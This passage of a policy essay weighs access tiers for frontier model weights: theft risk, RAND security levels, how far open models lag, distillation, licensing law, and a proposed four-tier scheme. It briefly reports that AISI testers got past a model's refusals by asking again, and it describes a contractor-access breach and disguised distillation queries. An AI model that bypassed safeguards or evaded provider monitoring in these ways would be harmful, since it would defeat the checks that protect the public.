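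The November 2026 rule could provide a better test of the idea that allies need a say. The five countries it names had no vote on it, and Malaysia and Singapore have a lot of data centre business at stake, but there is still no good alternative to the best American chips. If both governments keep cooperating for several years, that would count against the idea, though less so if they cooperated only because Washington had threatened to downgrade them further.

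## Designing access tiers for model weights

An export licence for a fermenter allows one machine to go to one site. A developer that sends a customer a model's weights hands over the whole product as a file, which anyone who breaks into the customer's computer can copy. The live cultures on the Australia Group's lists are the nearest equivalent, since a laboratory can grow as much as it likes from one sample. But growing a culture takes more skill than running stolen weights, which requires little more than computers.

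The research organisation RAND (2024) explains why the weights are the best thing to steal from an AI developer. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million to train, while running it cost less than half a cent per 750 words. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost. They also need the model's architecture (the design of the network), but they may be able to infer it from the weights.

A developer that offers only API access can log requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts. Developers that publish the weights permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

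Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Anthropic could close that route, but if the contractor had held the weights, closing its account would not have removed copies already made.

Customers worry about losing access. In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone, and a customer with its own copy could have kept using them. AISI counts it among the benefits of open-weight models that users can run them privately and no provider can change or withdraw them. An ally therefore has good reason to want the weights, but the developer has good reason to keep them because it could not withdraw a model after handing over a copy.

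### How long a control can matter

Keeping weights secret works only until somebody publishes a model that is as good. Several groups have measured how long that takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day an open model's weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on the same index. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the gap on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of task that each kind of model can finish. AISI tests hacking skills, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

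| Who measured | What they compared | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on the day the weights came out | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

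Raschka's figures show the gap at its smallest, because it grows daily until the next strong open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The trend is less clear than the size of the gap. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability has narrowed since then. For general ability, Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average lag was three months, not four. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging several years of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. AISI says its result does not predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that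 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

These figures put a rough limit on what the June 2026 order could have achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears stronger than Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's scores. Even if the Commerce Department had kept the order in force, foreigners could have downloaded a generally more capable model within five months. The order was about hacking, where open models lag further, but even there the delay might have been little more than half a year. The substitute would probably have been cheaper too. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

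Distillation helps open developers catch up without stealing any weights. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory also described how the companies disguised their requests.

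Nobody has published a figure for how much of the lag distillation removes. The agencies have an interest in stressing theft, since the alternative explanation is that Chinese developers are skilled. But Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, also found that the methods are becoming more sophisticated. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts that the gains will last. He argued in April that detection is improving, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

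A developer can detect distillation only while the model stays on its own servers. A customer that holds the weights can query the model without limits or monitoring, so a tier that provides weights also makes unlimited distillation possible. Developers can lose their methods too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways outsiders could obtain them, and an employee could pass on some methods in a short conversation. Guarding the weights therefore protects only part of a lead, probably for months rather than years.

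### What others have proposed

RAND's 2024 study is the basis for most discussion of who could safely hold weights. It sorts sites into five security levels by which attackers they could stop. The first two levels are ordinary good practice and are not designed to stop insiders.

- SL3 would probably stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The site keeps the weights on dedicated devices, and staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult.
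- SL4 would probably stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. The site needs four independent layers of security, where SL3 needs two, and the hardware itself limits how fast data can leave.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It needs eight layers. Except for copies in active use, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection.

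RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes how the SL5 Task Force has brought together more than 50 participants to write a standard for SL5. In the Institute for Progress' *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

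A government could use these levels as a test for receiving weights, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks buyers to accept safeguards. But few sites would pass. Attack Surface AI puts even the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. Outsiders also struggle to check compliance. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog newsletter, complains that OpenAI's published "High" standard is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company meets it. The levels also do not fully cover the threat from a host government, which can order a site's owner to hand over a copy without breaking in.

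Differential access means giving the strongest models to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. Judging by AISI's figures, defenders have perhaps four to seven months before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards. But a list of defenders leaves out most of the people who need protection. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, but only if it installs the update. The firms most likely to get a head start are also those with the most staff to use it. Each new partner also creates another way for outsiders to gain unauthorized access, as the April incident suggests.

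*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in mid-2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. Managed access gives the public a filtered model and approved laboratories a fuller one. Officials or developers would judge a laboratory by its purpose and biosafety record, as licensing officers do when a laboratory orders anthrax. Many of these laboratories already have a licensing record.

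Managed access can hinder research that protects people, because vaccine developers and weapons makers ask some of the same questions. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that existing export rules may even be increasing the risk of bioweapons. One way this could happen is through the rules on deemed exports. Showing a foreign colleague how to produce a listed toxin can count as a deemed export, so a team of mixed nationalities checking whether a model gives such instructions might need a licence to read its answers.

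The public control category that Mayer Brown suggested for models would be more predictable than private letters, but technical thresholds go out of date. The United States took 22 months to adopt one set of Australia Group decisions, several times as long as open-weight models currently lag behind the frontier.

If officials also required a licence to publish weights, they would have to consider the free-speech arguments that Daniel Bernstein raised over encryption. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss but not the weights. They argue that trillions of parameters instruct a machine and express no idea to a reader, much like object code, which the appeals court in Bernstein's case did not protect. They acknowledge the counterargument that a language model's whole function is to produce expression,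 so a court may not be able to separate function from expression.

If a court did treat release as speech, Mark and Scher say a licensing system could survive with four safeguards:

1. clear standards for approval and refusal
2. prompt decisions
3. access to judicial review
4. a duty on the government to justify each refusal

They add that a court might not require these safeguards if the rules did not depend on the content of a model's output. But a test for weapons instructions does depend on content, so the government might have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think it could do so. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups. They also think an agency would need a new law from Congress. The secret framework that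 followed the June order would fail the first safeguard, because nobody outside can read its standards.

Supporters of open release want few controls or none. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims, and for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. When officials considered sanctions over Chinese open models, more than 230 organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Just Security argues that ending open development in America would push governments and universities towards Chinese models.

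Mozilla gives examples of small users who could be affected by controls on model weights. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that works offline on a phone. Neither use requires a model close to the strongest, so a control on only the strongest weights would not affect them.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

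*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects the choice between fully open and fully closed models. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Controls on the weights themselves have to apply before publication, because afterwards everyone has the same access.

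### The cost of a wide top tier

Each site that holds a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of having them stolen in a given year. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has a reliable estimate. If thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft among n sites that year is 1 − 0.99^n. The same arithmetic gives the chance that at least one supplier undercuts a refusal.

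| Sites holding the weights | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 18 | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |

Storing the weights in each of the allies and partners in the AI Diffusion Rule's top group would mean at least 18 sites. A single theft from any of them could defeat the controls, because the thief can copy the file or publish it. If each site has a 1 in 100 chance of theft per year, 100 sites would each have to cut that to about 1 in 2,000 to be as safe together as five. An average also doesn't show which sites are weak, and thieves look for those. One site with a 10 per cent yearly risk adds about as much danger as ten sites with a 1 per cent risk.

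The six-month column is there because of the lag before open-weight models catch up. If that lag is about six months, theft matters most during that period. A government could therefore allow few sites at first and more later, when a theft would do less harm.

Excluding too many recipients also has drawbacks. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that broad restrictions can push developers and buyers to other jurisdictions and leave officials knowing less about where models go. API access reduces this problem, since a developer can serve thousands of customers in a hundred countries without creating another copy of the weights.

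### A scheme with four tiers

The scheme below is one way to combine these ideas, and applies only to models clearly ahead of the best open ones in some dangerous ability, such as hacking. Developers could publish or export all other weights as they do now. They could also refuse any customer, even one the rules allow.

| Tier | What the recipient gets | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| General | API access with normal safeguards | Anyone outside the arms-embargoed countries; very heavy users must prove who they are |
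| Professional | API access with safeguards relaxed for one field | A named organisation with a stated purpose and vetted staff of any nationality |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuning (further training) on the developer's servers | A professional-tier organisation whose adapted model passes the developer's safety tests |
| Custody | The weights, at one named site | An approved organisation with an SL4 site, in a country that enforces export controls; at most ten sites per model |

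Adaptation has its own tier because fine-tuning can remove safeguards. If fine-tuning happens on the developer's servers, the developer can test the result and delete it, but a customer with the weights could retrain the model in private.

Access depends on separate assessments of the country, the organisation and the site. The country test covers whether the government prosecutes diversion, admits inspectors and promises not to seize the weights, none of which a company can control. Vetting the organisation is supposed to catch front companies like Imhausen's in Hong Kong. The site assessment measures how hard it would be to steal the weights. The location of a company's headquarters matters much less here than it did under the Diffusion Rule.

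A group of governments would agree on the criteria by consensus and publish them. As in the Australia Group, each government would then decide its own applications, report refusals to the others, and consult before approving a custody site that another member had refused. Publishing the criteria guards against favouritism. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the example of a president secretly giving one political party's committee early access to a model and denying it to the other's. The think tank wants any restriction to come with disclosure and judicial review.

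An applicant that fails would get a written list of what it lacks, and if it applies again, it would get an answer within 60 days. Each tier also has to offer enough benefits to be worth having, whereas adherence to the Australia Group offers few.

The power to withdraw access also needs limits. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June order. Under this scheme, officials could suspend access at once in an emergency, but the suspension would end after 14 days unless an independent reviewer upheld it. In other cases, customers would get 90 days' notice. Officials could start by suspending one customer or tightening the safeguards in one field. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) likewise calls for options short of a shutdown.

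Weights in a recipient's custody are harder to take back, because nobody can prove that the recipient has deleted every copy. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, may help. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for general use in 2024. With it, a developer could supply keys that expire each month. But the developer could then cut off an ally by withholding the next key, which would remove much of the independence the ally wanted from having the weights, and no design fully avoids this tradeoff.

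The controls on a model would end once anyone could download another model that did as well on the same tests of dangerous ability. Like the Wassenaar Arrangement's 64-bit ceiling, they would also expire unless the governments renewed them by consensus, in this case after six months. Comparing abilities avoids the flaw in the Diffusion Rule's exemption, which compared training operations. A rival could still end a control by publishing an equally capable model, but by then the control would protect very little.

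The next table separates the choices that the historical cases support from those that rest mostly on judgement.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| End a control when free equivalents exist | Supported: encryption buyers went to foreign suppliers, and the controls gave way |
| Publish criteria and explain refusals | Supported: Poland resented its rank under the Diffusion Rule and never got a specific reason |
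| Agree criteria with other governments | Supported, though by few cases: the Australia Group lasted, and key recovery collapsed when allies refused it |
| Ignore the nationality of vetted staff | Supported by one case: Anthropic could not check nationality and shut down for everyone |
| Make each step up worthwhile | Weakly supported: few countries adhere to the Australia Group's rules |
| Judge the site more than the headquarters | Judgement, with a parallel in nuclear safeguards |
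| Give defenders relaxed safeguards first | Judgement: Project Glasswing is too recent to assess |
| Require SL4 and allow only ten sites | Judgement: at 1 per cent each, ten sites carry a 10 per cent yearly risk |
| Set limits of 14, 60 and 90 days | Judgement |

### Three applicants

An allied government's laboratory tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It wants the weights of a new model so that it can study the model's internal workings and continue its work if Washington cuts off access. Its country belongs to the Australia Group and has prosecuted smugglers, so it passes the country test. The laboratory gets professional access within weeks and adaptation access soon after, which lets it measure how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards.

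Custody of the weights takes longer. An outside assessor finds that the laboratory has only two of the four independent layers of security that SL4 requires, and that it limits outgoing data with software alone. The government refuses custody and lists these faults. In the meantime, the laboratory can send its experiments to the developer, which runs them on its own machines and returns the results.

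Rebuilding might take more than a year, and by then an open model would probably have caught up with the one the laboratory first asked for. The approval therefore applies to the site and covers later models, as long as the site passes a yearly inspection. The custody tier might have no members at the start, since the developers are at about SL3. An empty tier would be awkward for a scheme meant to reassure allies, but lowering the requirement to SL3 would be worse, because SL3 will not keep out a determined intelligence service.

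A commercial data centre wants to host the same model for local banks. Its building meets SL4, but its country has never prosecuted anyone for diverting controlled goods and does not admit foreign inspectors. The company does not get the weights, but its own security team gets professional access, and the company can sell its customers API access from the developer's servers.

Refusing weights to a careful company because its government does not prosecute smugglers is hard on the company, which cannot make the government act. A Polish firm refused weights under the Diffusion Rule would have had much the same complaint. But here the company knows the reason for the refusal, and its government can fix the problem by prosecuting smugglers and admitting inspectors. Until it does, a thief there would have little to fear from the courts, and a theft of weights would harm every country.

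The banks may not wait, because the data centre could install an open model that is a few months behind, quite possibly a Chinese one, and would be good enough for most banking work. In the undercutting model, q is close to 1 for ordinary uses, so refusing the weights prevents almost none of them. The only reason to refuse is that it may still delay the spread of the model's best hacking abilities.

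A university team studying how viruses bind to human cells needs only API access. Its eight members come from five countries, none under an arms embargo. They sign up for general access and start work the same day, without a licence or a passport check. Under the June 2026 letter, the developer would have needed a licence to serve the team's foreign members.

After a month, the safeguards start blocking questions about a virus on the Australia Group's list. The team applies for professional access in biology, and the university's biosafety officer confirms the project and its staff. The developer relaxes the biology filter for those eight accounts and leaves the hacking filter unchanged. If one account later sends millions of unrelated questions in a week, the developer can suspend it on suspicion of distillation without affecting the other seven.
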